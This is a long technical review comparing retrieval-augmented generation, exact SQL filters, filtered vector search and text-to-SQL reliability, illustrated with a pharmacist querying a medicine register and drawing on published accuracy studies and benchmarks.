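| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 3.2 | 11.1 | 9.6 | 36.5 | 53.8 |

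The groups are small (63 and 52 questions), so Claude's 3.2% is two answers. But the difference between the two halves of the table is large. When the text was insufficient, Gemini gave wrong answers four times as often as right ones.

Retrieved text may even lead a model to give more wrong answers than it would with no text. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a summary of the same research, the smaller model Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no text and 66.1% with insufficient text. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the second covers only questions for which the search did badly, and these are probably harder. But difficulty seems unlikely to explain a sixfold rise. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text makes a model more confident.

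Clear instructions don't reliably stop a model from answering when the retrieved pages lack the answer. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the prompt described earlier with sets of pages that did not contain the answer, and the model gave a false answer 54.3% of the time. They then added up to eight worked examples, half of which showed the model declining to answer, and saw no significant improvement.

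These models are old now, and newer ones may fail differently. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on scientific questions with noisy retrieved text. GPT-5.5 was good at picking out the relevant documents, but the details of its answers typically came from its training, not from the documents.

The definition also has a gap. If the search for the pharmacist's question returns only M1, the text supports a plausible answer, Alvorin, and so counts as sufficient, even if the register holds three other qualifying medicines that the search missed. When an answer should include every record of some kind, no one can tell from the retrieved records alone whether the list is complete.

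### When memory and evidence disagree

Sometimes the passage does contain an answer, but it contradicts what the model learned in training. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions, including 249 on drug dosages. They asked each model the question alone, then again with a document in which they had sometimes changed the answer. They changed dosages by multiplying the true figure by a factor from 0.1 to 10.

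GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer from a document 61% of the time when its own answer had been right, and Claude Opus did so 31% of the time. When the document was right and their own answers had been wrong, the six models kept those answers in only 4% to 7% of cases.

The models were also less likely to accept an error the further it was from the truth. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It accepted a document that gave 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. This offers some protection against absurd errors, but little against those a clerk or a search engine is likely to introduce, such as the approval year from a neighbouring record.

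Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, ran a similar test on fifteen newer systems. They took questions that each system had answered correctly from memory and changed one statement in the evidence so that it supported a particular false answer. One prompt told the system to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken. The other let it rely on its own knowledge. On a set of trivia questions, the systems switched to the false answer at these rates, averaged over three positions of the answer in the text:

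| System | Told to trust the documents | Free to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 20% | 8% |
| Four small open models (average) | 37% | 25% |
| Four agents trained to search (average) | 48% | 38% |

The best models are much harder to mislead than GPT-4o was in 2024, although this may be partly because trivia is easier to remember than drug dosages. The agents are more worrying because they were misled most, despite being built for searching. The experiment doesn't show that their training caused this, since they differ from the other systems in other ways.

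Builders who use a verified database are likely to choose the first prompt. In a separate check on two small models, it raised the rate of switching to false answers by 14.0 and 9.7 percentage points and didn't clearly help the models correct their wrong answers. How much a model relies on a document can also depend on how the question is worded. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Rewording the question alone shifted the share of answers from memory by up to 95 percentage points.

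So should the system follow the record or the model? Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, prove that no fixed rule is best everywhere. Let π be the share of cases in which the retrieved text gives the right answer, and let a score be the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A fixed rule that scores S(1) when the text is right and S(0) when it is wrong has an overall score of

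```
S(π) = π · S(1) + (1 − π) · S(0)
```

The average score of a method that follows retrieved text rises linearly with how often the text is right. In tests with one Qwen model, such methods scored between 64 and 72 when the text was right and between −57 and −74 when it was wrong. A method near the middle, with scores of 68 and −66, would average about 61 if the text were right 95% of the time and 1 if it were right half the time. The model's memory alone scored about −1, so following the text is better if the text is right in at least 48% of cases.

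This favours following the record when the store is a good register. But π depends on the search as well as the store, because it measures whether the retrieved text answers the question correctly. Even with a perfectly accurate register, π is low if the search keeps returning records for the wrong medicine.

Pham and Tran instead tell the system what π is, have the model state its own knowledge with a calibrated confidence, and let the system answer only if the best candidate is more likely right than wrong. When they set π to its true value, this method beat the best fixed method at every mixture of right and wrong texts, by up to 26 points. An operator would have to estimate π, however. The gains also vanished where the model lacked the relevant knowledge, as it likely does for most entries in a register.

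Models also reason less well about unfamiliar records. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia excerpts with invented ones, keeping everything else the same. All nine models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, got worse at reasoning questions whose answers changed with the new details. The largest drop for any type of question was 15.7%. The models rarely gave the real-world answer by mistake, so they weren't simply reciting from memory. Familiar material seems to help them reason, and a register contains little of it.

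### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to check whether the retrieved text is sufficient and to decline if it isn't. Joren and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro could make this judgement with 93% accuracy, which means about 8 mistakes on their 115 questions. But even a perfect check has a price. The numbers in the earlier table show what would have happened if each model had declined all 52 questions with insufficient text:

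| Model | Wrong answers avoided | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 12 |

This trade is good for Gemini and Claude but bad for GPT-4o, unless a wrong answer does more than one and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good. In every case, at least 45% of the questions would go unanswered. More correct answers would be lost on easier collections, where the models often answered correctly without sufficient text (GPT-4o did so about 60% of the time on HotpotQA). I would give this loss less weight for a register, where the user wants an answer that the records support and can't check a lucky guess. The same applies to the lawyers in *StrucChunk*.

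A gentler method combines the sufficiency check with the model's confidence in its answer, and the model declines to answer when the combined score is below a chosen threshold. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the share of correct answers among those given by up to 10%. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA, the gain was over 5% with about 30% of questions left unanswered. The check did not improve results for Gemma on MuSiQue, a harder dataset.

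Training a model to abstain backfired when Joren and colleagues tried it on Mistral 7B, a small open model. They trained it on 2,000 examples, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 where the text was insufficient. On MuSiQue, the share of questions it declined fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Training on the ordinary answers alone had cut abstention to zero, so the 400 examples had some effect, but far too little. This was one small model with a brief and unstable training run, and larger developers have done better, as with Gemini 4 Argon.

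Amiraz and colleagues had more success when they instead trained models to answer correctly despite distracting passages. Training on highly distracting passages raised accuracy by up to 7.5% over ordinary RAG training.

Searching again is the most attractive remedy because it can turn a refusal into an answer. Rashtchian and Juan tested Google's agents on 824 questions that require several steps, with three unrelated collections mixed in as distractions. The system chose the right collection and answered 90.1% of the questions correctly, and Google reports gains of up to 34% over standard RAG on tests of factual accuracy. These are a vendor's results for its own product, and they don't separate wrong answers from refusals in the remaining 9.9%, which is an important difference for a pharmacist.

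Searching more pages also adds irrelevant text, which gives the model more chances to answer before it reaches the right page. Wang and colleagues saw this when they gave Gemini 1.5 Pro pages in batches of 60 and stopped at its first answer. When the best matches came first, an average of fewer than 0.5 irrelevant batches preceded the right one. Reversing the order raised that average to 3.8 and made the model considerably less accurate, even though the right page was still in the sequence.

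## What can an exact database filter guarantee that similarity search cannot?

An exact filter is a condition on stored fields that each record either meets or fails. The SQL query for the pharmacist's question, shown in full earlier, joins three of them:

```
WHERE ingredient = 'tarvastin' AND status = 'authorised' AND approved < 2015
```

The filter returns only M1, because each of the other records fails one condition. Corvelin, which tied with Alvorin in the word-counting similarity search, fails because 2018 is not less than 2015.

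### The guarantee and its conditions

For a table T and a condition φ, the result of the filter is

```
result = { t in T : φ(t) is true }
```

This definition guarantees that every row the query returns meets the condition and that the query misses no row that meets it. Similarity search lacks the second guarantee in particular, so nobody can tell from the retrieved passages whether a list is complete. With the filter, "Alvorin is the only one" is as well supported as "Alvorin is one", and a larger register would not weaken either statement.

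If no row meets the condition, an exact filter returns nothing, and the system can report that the register lists no such medicine. A similarity search for the ten nearest records always returns ten, however poor the match.

Both promises depend on the condition being right, and a model that translates the question into SQL may get it wrong. Even a sensible-looking condition can miss rows. If a clerk had entered Alvorin's ingredient as "tarvastin sodium", it would not equal 'tarvastin', and the query would skip that row. A blank field can also make a query miss a row, because SQL treats a comparison with a blank value as unknown, and WHERE keeps only rows for which the condition is true. If nobody had filled in Alvorin's approval year, the query would return no rows, and a system might tell the pharmacist that no such medicine exists.

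The guarantee applies to the rows in the register, and to the medicines themselves only as far as the register describes them correctly.

### Why embeddings cannot replace the filter

A similarity search ranks records but has no rule for where to stop. To work as a filter, it would need embeddings that rank every qualifying record above all others, for every question someone might ask. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem about how many numbers each embedding needs for this.

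Suppose a store has n records and any k of them might be the right answer to some question. All embeddings have length 1, and the lowest-scoring right record must beat the highest-scoring wrong one by at least 2γ. The gap matters because rounding and messy text would upset a smaller one. The number of dimensions d (the length of each list of numbers) must then satisfy

```
d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)
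```

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k records.

The proof bounds how many question embeddings fit into the space. Any two different answer sets each contain a record that the other lacks. The question for each set must score its own record higher than the other set's record by 2γ, so the embeddings of the two questions must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the question embeddings therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes shows that there can be at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of these balls, and there must be one for each of the C(n, k) answer sets.

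With γ at 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard, a million records need at least 12 dimensions if the answers are pairs and 52 if they are sets of ten. These minimums are small compared with the size of real embeddings, which usually have fewer than 1,000 dimensions in web-scale search and about 4,096 at the largest in research. But the requirement is higher in practice. When the researchers adjusted the embeddings directly to fit every pair, with no text involved, 18 dimensions were enough for only 99 records, although the formula gives a minimum of just 4.

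Their test of real models, LIMIT, is about as simple as a search task can be. It has 50,000 short descriptions of people and the things they like, and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes apples?", each with exactly two right answers. The answers cover nearly every possible pair from a group of 46 people. The table gives each method's recall in its top 2 and top 100 results:

| Search method | In the top 2 | In the top 100 |
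|---|---|---|
| Promptriever (best model with one embedding per text) | 3.0% | 18.9% |
| Gemini Embed | 1.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 Embed | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (many embeddings per text) | 23.1% | 54.8% |
| BM25 keyword search | 85.7% | 93.6% |

If the likes were in a table, a one-line SQL query would answer each question correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro also answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given them in one prompt with the 46 relevant descriptions.

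The theorem probably does not explain the results in the table, later research suggests. Weller and colleagues found that 12 dimensions are enough for the version with only 46 descriptions, yet models with thousands of dimensions did badly on it. Wang, Yin and colleagues prove in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* that if any gap will do, however small, the dimension needed depends only on k, the size of the set to be retrieved, and not on n, the number of records. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) find in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that the dimension needed for the largest possible gap grows as k log(n/k). For sets of ten, going from a million records to a billion raises that dimension by only 60%.

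The harder part seems to be turning a question into the right point in the space. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, kept the document embeddings fixed and calculated the best possible embedding for each question. These embeddings would give recall of at least 95% on nearly all of their 20 datasets. With the models' own question embeddings, recall rarely passed 50% and was often below 25%. After extra training on LIMIT, one Qwen3 model learned all of its training questions, but its recall on new ones was 6.8%, even though the answers came from the same 46 people. A model with many embeddings per text reached 99.8% after similar training. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, found the same pattern on another benchmark, ANDOR, where training barely improved models that use one embedding per text.

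The geometry does become an obstacle when the answer is a long list. A formula by Wang, Yin and colleagues limits the gap between right and wrong records to about 1/√k in a large store, where k is the number of right records, however many dimensions are used. If any 100 medicines out of 10,000 might be the answer, the gap can't exceed 0.1. This makes the theorem's requirement of 0.2 impossible to meet, so Weller and colleagues' figure of 233 dimensions for this case is, if anything, too optimistic. Simple questions pick out far fewer sets than "any 100 medicines", but each added condition makes more sets possible. The exact filter has no such limit and returns 100 rows as reliably as one.

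Exact matching misses synonyms. When Weller and colleagues replaced the things people like with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", keyword search's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3's fell by 39%. An SQL condition that matches only "glasses" would likewise miss a person whose record says "spectacles".

### Combining a filter with similarity search

Some questions need both methods. A pharmacist might ask which authorised medicines approved before 2015 have leaflets that describe something like restless sleep. The database stores status and year in columns, but leaflets can describe the side effect in many ways. Databases that store embeddings therefore let users add a filter to a similarity search, and the order of the two steps matters a great deal.

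Suppose that 1% of a million records match a filter, and that whether a record matches is unrelated to its similarity to the question. If the system fetches the 100 most similar records and then filters them, it will keep one on average, and there is a 37% chance that it will keep none. To be 95% sure of keeping at least ten, it would have to fetch almost 1,600. If it filters first, it keeps all 10,000 matching records and can then rank them by similarity.

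The assumption that the filter is independent of similarity often fails. *E2E* (2026) distinguishes global selectivity, the share of all records that qualify, from local selectivity, the share among those near the question. A search for "tarvastin side effects" with a filter on tarvastin has high local selectivity, so filtering after the search would do little harm. A search for new cancer treatments with a filter for approval before 1990 might have no qualifying records near the question.

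One remedy is to keep fetching records until enough of them pass the filter. According to *Generalized Range Filtering Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026), the database Milvus does this by starting with as many records as the user wants and repeatedly doubling the number. In the example above, a request for ten would most likely stop at 1,280 records, after seven doublings. This works, but the computation required rises quickly as the filter gets stricter, a point that *Query-aware Routing for Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search* (2026) also makes.

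Other designs change the search itself. Comparing a question with every embedding is slow in a large store, so most systems use an index that finds close records without checking all of them, at the price of sometimes missing one. A common type is a graph that links each record to others with similar embeddings. The search starts somewhere in the graph and moves from link to link towards the question. Iff, Brügger and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Algorithms on Transformer-based Embedding Vectors*, sort the ways of adding a filter into four groups:

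| Design | What it does | Where it struggles |
|---|---|---|
| Filter after the search | Fetches similar records, then discards those that fail | Few records qualify |
| Filter first | Lists every qualifying record, then compares each with the question | Very many records qualify |
| Filter during the search | Follows links only through qualifying records | Few records qualify, so the graph breaks into disconnected pieces |
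| Joint index | Builds the fields and the embeddings into one structure | The condition is of a kind that the index wasn't built for |

ACORN filters during the search. It stores extra links to reduce the risk of a broken graph, and it can step past a record that fails the filter to reach that record's neighbours. Filtered-DiskANN is a joint index for labels such as "authorised", and it starts its search from records with the right label. For ranges such as years, iRangeGraph divides the whole span into halves, quarters and so on, and builds a graph for each piece. A search for 2005 to 2014 then combines the pieces that cover those years.

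*PipeANN-Filter* (2026) recommends filtering during the search when a moderate share of records qualifies, whereas Iff and colleagues prefer a joint index in that case. Both recommend filtering before the search when few records qualify, as is the case for most questions to a register.

A few of these methods, such as NHQ and HQANN, treat a mismatch in a field as extra distance rather than excluding the record, so a withdrawn medicine with a very similar leaflet could still appear in the results. Most other methods guarantee that everything they return passes the filter. Unlike an exact filter, however, they don't guarantee returning every record that passes, because they return only the number of records requested and may miss some of the closest.

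The number of matching records that a filtered similarity search misses varies a lot. Iff and colleagues tested eleven methods on research paper abstracts, with filters on fields such as date and category. With 100,000 abstracts, the specialised methods were up to ten times as fast as ACORN, the most flexible method. With 2.7 million, three of the methods found less than 25% of the records they should have found, though poor settings may be part of the reason. *Attribute Filtering in Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) also reports uneven results, which were good for range filters but unstable for label filters.

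For a register, the older method of filtering first and then ranking every qualifying record by similarity is usually best. Ranking 10,000 records with 1,000-number embeddings takes about ten million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. Filtering first also keeps the complete list of qualifying records, so the system can tell the pharmacist exactly how many there are even if it displays only the ten most similar.

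### Google's Data Commons experiment

In September 2024, Google released DataGemma, experimental models that look up statistics in Data Commons, its public store of more than 250 billion figures from sources such as census bureaus and the United Nations. The models are long outdated, but their evaluation is still useful because it covers the separate steps between a question and an exact record. *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two methods.

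In interleaved retrieval, the model writes its answer as usual but adds a lookup question next to each statistic. In an example from Chen and Ramaswami (2024), *Grounding AI in reality with a little help from Data Commons*, the model writes its own figure for California's population, 39 million, and the question "What is the population of California?", and software fetches the official figure. In their account, the official figure replaces the model's own, but the version in the paper shows the user both.

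In table retrieval, a DataGemma model turns the user's question into several simpler ones. Data Commons returns whole tables, and a second model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, receives them in its prompt and writes the answer. The prompts averaged 38,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the longest had 348,000.

In both methods, the model writes a plain question instead of SQL, and other software splits the question into a statistic, a place and an operation such as ranking or comparing. The software then fits these parts into one of a few fixed templates, such as "How many XX in YY", and runs the matching lookup. Templates are a sensible choice because they prevent the model from writing a malformed query. But although the lookup is exact, the software chooses which statistic to look up by similarity, using an embedding search over the names of the available variables.

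Radhakrishnan and colleagues wrote 101 test questions by hand, 96 of them about public statistics. Their own team did most of the judging, as they acknowledge, although outside raters checked the interleaved answers. For interleaved retrieval, the results cover only the cases where Data Commons returned a figure:

| Interleaved retrieval | Smaller model (366 figures) | Larger model (114 figures) |
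|---|---|---|
| Data Commons figure right | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Model's own figure right | 4.9% | 16.7% |
| Both right | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Both wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |

Replacing the larger model's figures with the retrieved ones would have corrected about 56 errors and introduced about 8, so the lookup was clearly useful. Still, around 40% of the figures retrieved from a store of official statistics were wrong for the question. Faulty responses from the Data Commons interface accounted for 21% to 27% of the returned figures, although the paper says there are "no fears of hallucinations" because the interface's language model only translates queries. Often the exact statistic was missing and the interface returned a related one, as similarity search does.

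Table retrieval looks far better at first. The columns below refer to the model that wrote the lookup questions:

| Table retrieval | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers that matched the retrieved tables | 98.6% of 210 | 98.9% of 190 |
| Correct inferences | 71.9% of 82 | 76.4% of 123 |
| Wrong inferences | 6.1% | 19.5% |
| Inferences that the data did not support | 22.0% | 4.1% |
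| Questions answered without Data Commons figures | 77 of 101 | 72 of 101 |

The 99% and 58% figures measure different things. For table retrieval, the judges compared each number with the retrieved table, so the 99% measures groundedness, or how accurately Gemini copied the numbers. For interleaved retrieval, they asked whether the number was right for the user's question, so the 58% also reflects the choice of statistic. A number copied accurately from the wrong table would pass the first check but fail the second.

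About a quarter of the conclusions drawn from those accurate numbers were wrong or unsupported. One answer left out a country that belonged in the top five. Another cited a median age of 35 as evidence of many young professionals and families. An exact query can rank countries without omitting any, so the first error was avoidable, but no query could have prevented the second.

The larger model's system answered most questions, 72 in all, without Data Commons figures. For about 31 of these, the store had no relevant data. For another 22, the lookup questions were incomplete or wrong, and in 6 cases Gemini had the tables and didn't use them. The remaining 13 were outside the subject of public statistics or the interface couldn't handle them. The 99% accuracy therefore applies to the numbers in fewer than a third of the answers.

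*Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* (Shah, 2025) announced a Google server that lets any agent query Data Commons through a common standard for connecting models to tools. Its first use was an agent for searching tens of millions of figures on health financing, built with the ONE Campaign, which advocates for investment in Africa. In December 2025 Moscoe, Shah and Betts announced a version for Gemini's command-line program in *Announcing the Data Commons Gemini CLI extension*. Google has hosted the server since February 2026, so users no longer need to install it, as Moscoe (2026) explains in *Access public data insights faster*. According to the first two announcements, the data reduces hallucinations, but none of the three gives an error rate. Repeating the 2024 test with a current agent would be useful, because it can detect that it has received the wrong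 statistic and send another query.

### When a model is the filter

Some conditions have no column. If the register stored each medicine's leaflet as text, a pharmacist might want every medicine whose leaflet advises against driving. One solution is to have a language model read each leaflet and answer yes or no. *Semantic Operators* (2024), which introduced a system called LOTUS, builds this into database queries. Its semantic filter looks almost the same as the exact one:

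```
result = { t in T : M(t, "the leaflet advises against driving") = 1 }
```

The only change is that a model decides whether a row qualifies. *Beyond Linear LLM Invocation* (2026) presents the operation as the counterpart of ordinary database selection, with one model call per row. A semantic join, which looks for matches across two tables, needs one call for every pair of rows. Joining two tables of 10,000 rows each would take 100 million calls.

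The query still returns exactly the rows that the model accepts, but this guarantees much less because the model can misjudge any row. Small error rates matter a lot when few rows qualify. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 leaflets advise against driving and the model misjudges 1% of each kind. It will accept 99 of those 100 leaflets and 99 of the other 9,900, so half of the resulting list will be wrong.

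LOTUS does offer accuracy guarantees, but only relative to its own full procedure. To save money, it uses a cheaper method to decide many of the rows, and guarantees with a chosen probability that the result stays close to the full procedure's. In one fact-checking test, with a target of 0.9 and an allowed failure probability of 0.2, the cheaper version ran 1.7 times as fast and kept 99.8% of the full version's accuracy. However, if the full procedure misreads a leaflet, a faithful approximation will probably misread it too. *PROBE* (2026), a later system of the same kind, states that the model's labels "are not assumed to be ground truth".

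The model wrongly accepts far fewer leaflets if the exact filters run first. Suppose that filters on status and year cut the 10,000 medicines to 200, including all 100 with the warning. With the same 1% error rate, the model would accept 99 right leaflets and one wrong one, and it would need 200 calls instead of 10,000.

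## How often do models write the wrong query, and can it be caught before it runs?

An exact filter is only as reliable as the query that contains it, and in text-to-SQL a language model writes the query. Some of its mistakes are easy to catch. If the query names a column that doesn't exist, the database returns an error and the system can try again. A missing condition is harder to catch, because the query still runs and returns an answer to a different question. For example, if the query omits the condition on status, nothing in the result shows that Besotan is off the market.

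*TAHOE* (2026), which describes a text-to-SQL system that learns from its errors, distinguishes two kinds of mistake by how they are detected. The database rejects a malformed query, but finding a query that runs and returns the wrong data requires a known right answer or a person who checks. In *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 could correct its failed queries. Timeouts aside, this automatic repair fixed every failure except one undefined column, but it did nothing for queries that ran and returned the wrong rows.

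### Six ways to get a query wrong

*GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) sorts the errors in business queries into types, six of which concern what the query requests. Illustrating all six requires a second table in the register, `sales`, with one row for each medicine, region and month. Its columns include the medicine's ID and ingredient, and the numbers of packs sold and returned.

| Error | Example | What happens |
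|---|---|---|
| Invented column | `WHERE licence = 'authorised'` | The database rejects the query, because the column's name is `status` |
| Wrong formula | `SUM(packs)` for net sales, instead of `SUM(packs - returned)` | The total includes packs that pharmacies sent back |
| Wrong join | `JOIN sales ON sales.ingredient = medicines.ingredient` | Alvorin's total includes sales of Corvelin |
| Double counting | `COUNT(*)` instead of `COUNT(DISTINCT medicine_id)` | Two medicines that sold in one region every month for a year count as 24 |
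| Missing filter | No `status = 'authorised'` | Besotan appears in a list of current medicines |
| Missing access rule | No `region = 'North'` | A manager who may see only the North gets every region |

A join combines two tables by matching a column in one with a column in the other. The third query should have matched the medicines' IDs. Of these errors, only the invented column stops a query from running.

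Some wrong queries produce absurd numbers. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, tested models on a retail database that holds a separate stock count for every day. The models frequently added the daily counts together, which gave totals about 1,000 times too high. Someone who knows the business would notice that error, but one extra medicine in a list is much harder to spot.

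### Current accuracy

The standard measure is execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the model's query returns the same result as a reference query. BIRD, one of the most widely used benchmarks, has 12,751 questions about 95 databases. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a survey by Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), gives 81.67% as the best published result on BIRD. A single Google model reached 80.04% in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. Human experts scored about 93% when BIRD's creators tested them.

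Spider 2.0-Snow is closer to what companies need, since many of its 547 questions involve databases with more than 1,000 columns. On XLANG Lab's official *Spider 2.0* leaderboard, an agent built on OpenAI's o1-preview scored 24%, and by May 2026 the top system scored 90%.

Sarı's *AIM-Text-to-SQL Benchmark*, which tested 83 models on 759 BIRD questions for the industry analyst AIMultiple, is the best source on the newest models. In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 87.8%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 86.4% and Gemini 4 Argon with 78.6%. These scores leave out 236 questions whose reference query a panel of five models judged broken, and any question for which the model chose the wrong database. Each model's score therefore covers a different set of questions, so a gap of a point or two means little.

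One question was which state Mercer University is in. Two models searched for any name containing "Mercer", so they returned Mercer County Community College in New Jersey as well as the university in Georgia.

The scoring rule can affect measured accuracy more than the model does. Claude Sonnet 5 matched the reference result on 31% of its questions, or 38.5% after Sarı removed those with broken references. It scored 71% on the full set when it got credit for every answer that a jury of other models accepted. Many of the accepted answers differed from the reference only by an extra column.

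### Errors in the answer keys

The people who write reference queries make mistakes too. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 263 of the 498 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD. That is 52.8%. In Spider 2.0-Snow they found errors in 76 of the 121 questions with public reference queries, or 62.8%. (An earlier version of the paper gave 66.1% for Spider.)

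An AI agent first ran test queries against each database and reported suspected errors. Two of the researchers independently checked every report, and all four discussed the cases on which they disagreed. They then looked for similar errors in other questions about the same databases and, for BIRD, added those from an earlier audit. A question can have more than one of these flaws:

| Flaw | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow | Example from BIRD |
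|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't match the question | 77 | 37 | The query includes boundary values that the question excludes |
| The query misreads the data or the tables | 152 | 44 | It sorts lap times as text, so 11 minutes counts as faster than 2 minutes |
| The annotator lacked knowledge of the subject | 28 | 9 | It uses "K-12" figures for grades 1 to 12, although they include kindergarten |
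| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to a column in either of two tables |

Models also make several of the annotators' mistakes. In one BIRD database, annotators had marked the column that separates schools from school districts as useless, so their queries about schools didn't filter out districts.

"Errors" here include reference queries for ambiguous questions, which may still give one reasonable answer. But the human review focused on questions the agent had flagged, so it probably missed some errors.

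To see how much the errors matter, Jin and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's development set, corrected the 48 that needed it and reran 16 open-source systems. CHESS's accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, which moved it from seventh place to a tie for first. The previous leader, Contextual-SQL, fell to seventh. The correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order. With 16 systems, a correlation that weak could be due to chance.

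Part of CHESS's gain came from more accurate marking. In 12 cases, its answer went from being marked wrong to being marked right when only the reference query changed, and in 11 of these its original query already matched the corrected reference. But the researchers also reworded 19 questions and fixed the background information supplied with 17, which made the task clearer.

A system that scores 80% on BIRD may therefore be wrong on more or fewer than one question in five. Some answers marked wrong are right, and some marked right repeat an annotator's mistake, as SFT CodeS-15B did on two questions when it counted duplicates. Jin and colleagues audited a version of Spider 2.0-Snow from before its maintainers revised the reference queries in October 2025, so the 62.8% figure can't be applied to the later score of 90%. The leaderboards are good evidence that text-to-SQL has improved a great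 deal, but they are a poor guide to how often a given system is wrong.

### Writing the definitions down

Many queries are wrong because the model lacks a fact that no table contains. For example, you can't tell from the register's columns whether "sales" should include packs that pharmacies later returned. A semantic layer records such facts in a maintained list of approved definitions, joins and filters that links users' words to the raw tables. For the register, it might define sales as net of returns and "on the market" as `status = 'authorised'`.

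Rumiantsau and Fokeev, who work for Cube, a company that sells semantic layers, measured how much a simple version helps. They asked three models 100 questions about a Microsoft sample database, first giving them only the structure of its 25 tables, then adding a short document by an analyst (8,969 characters, though they describe it as 4 KB). The analyst explained that "sales" means online sales by default and that promotion number 1 means no discount. The analyst also noted that the data end in December 2009, so a query for "last quarter" that counts back from today finds nothing.

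Each model wrote one query per question, with no chance to test or revise it. One reference query ran out of memory, which left 99 questions:

| Model | Right with tables only | Right with document | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

The document added 17 to 23 points, while only 5 points separated the best and worst models without it. But with only 99 questions, the study could easily have missed a real difference of several points between models. The analyst knew the dataset, and Rumiantsau and Fokeev concede that a document written without contact with the benchmark might have helped less. A Claude model graded the answers both with and without the document, so any bias towards its own family shouldn't affect the gain much.

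Almost a third of the answers were still wrong. Many of these involved calculations that the document didn't define, such as percentiles. A model can also misapply or ignore the document. With some commercial semantic layers, the model only names the measures, and software builds the SQL from the approved definitions. A request for an undefined measure then produces an error instead of a made-up formula.

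### Checking the query first

Another safeguard is to check the query before it runs. In many databases, the EXPLAIN command plans a query without executing it, which exposes malformed SQL and columns that don't exist. *PV-SQL* (2026) starts with this check, then runs the query to catch errors such as division by zero. Finally, it compares the query with the wording of the question. For example, if the question contains "total", the query should contain SUM. This comparison doesn't catch a query that sums the wrong column.

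Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, built a validator for Oracle databases. It puts the names of the relevant tables and columns in the prompt, then compares every column in the resulting query with the database's live catalogue. It rewrites predictable slips itself and returns the rest to the model with a list of corrections. They tested it on 500 questions with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024:

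| Setup | Didn't run | Ran, wrong result | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the tables | 97.6% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| SAL | 2.6% | 34.8% | 62.6% |

SAL almost eliminated failed queries, and most of them became right answers. But wrong answers that looked fine rose from almost none to more than a third of the total. Users would soon have given up on the system without SAL, though with it they have no easy way to tell which answers are wrong. A hand-written list of tables and columns, with no validator, reached 62.0% accuracy, so most of the improvement probably came from putting the column names in the prompt.

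### GROUND

Pillai's system, GROUND, adds checks on meaning and on access. Pillai first tested it on an invented database of car dealers. It handles a question in four steps:

1. Software assembles a prompt containing the approved formulas, joins and filters, a glossary, and the rule for which rows this user may see.
2. The model returns either a query or an abstention, such as a request for clarification or a statement that the measure has no approved definition.
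3. Code checks the query for the six errors listed earlier and for needless cost.
4. If a check fails, the model receives a list of the failures and can revise the query or abstain. It gets up to three revisions.

In one example, the manager of the West region asks for last month's service revenue. A model that knew only the table structure added up the right columns for the right month, but for every dealer and every kind of job. The approved definition requires four more conditions, and the access rule adds the last one:

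```
    repair_order_status = 'CLOSED'
AND customer_type = 'RETAIL'
AND line_status = 'POSTED'
AND dealer_status = 'ACTIVE'
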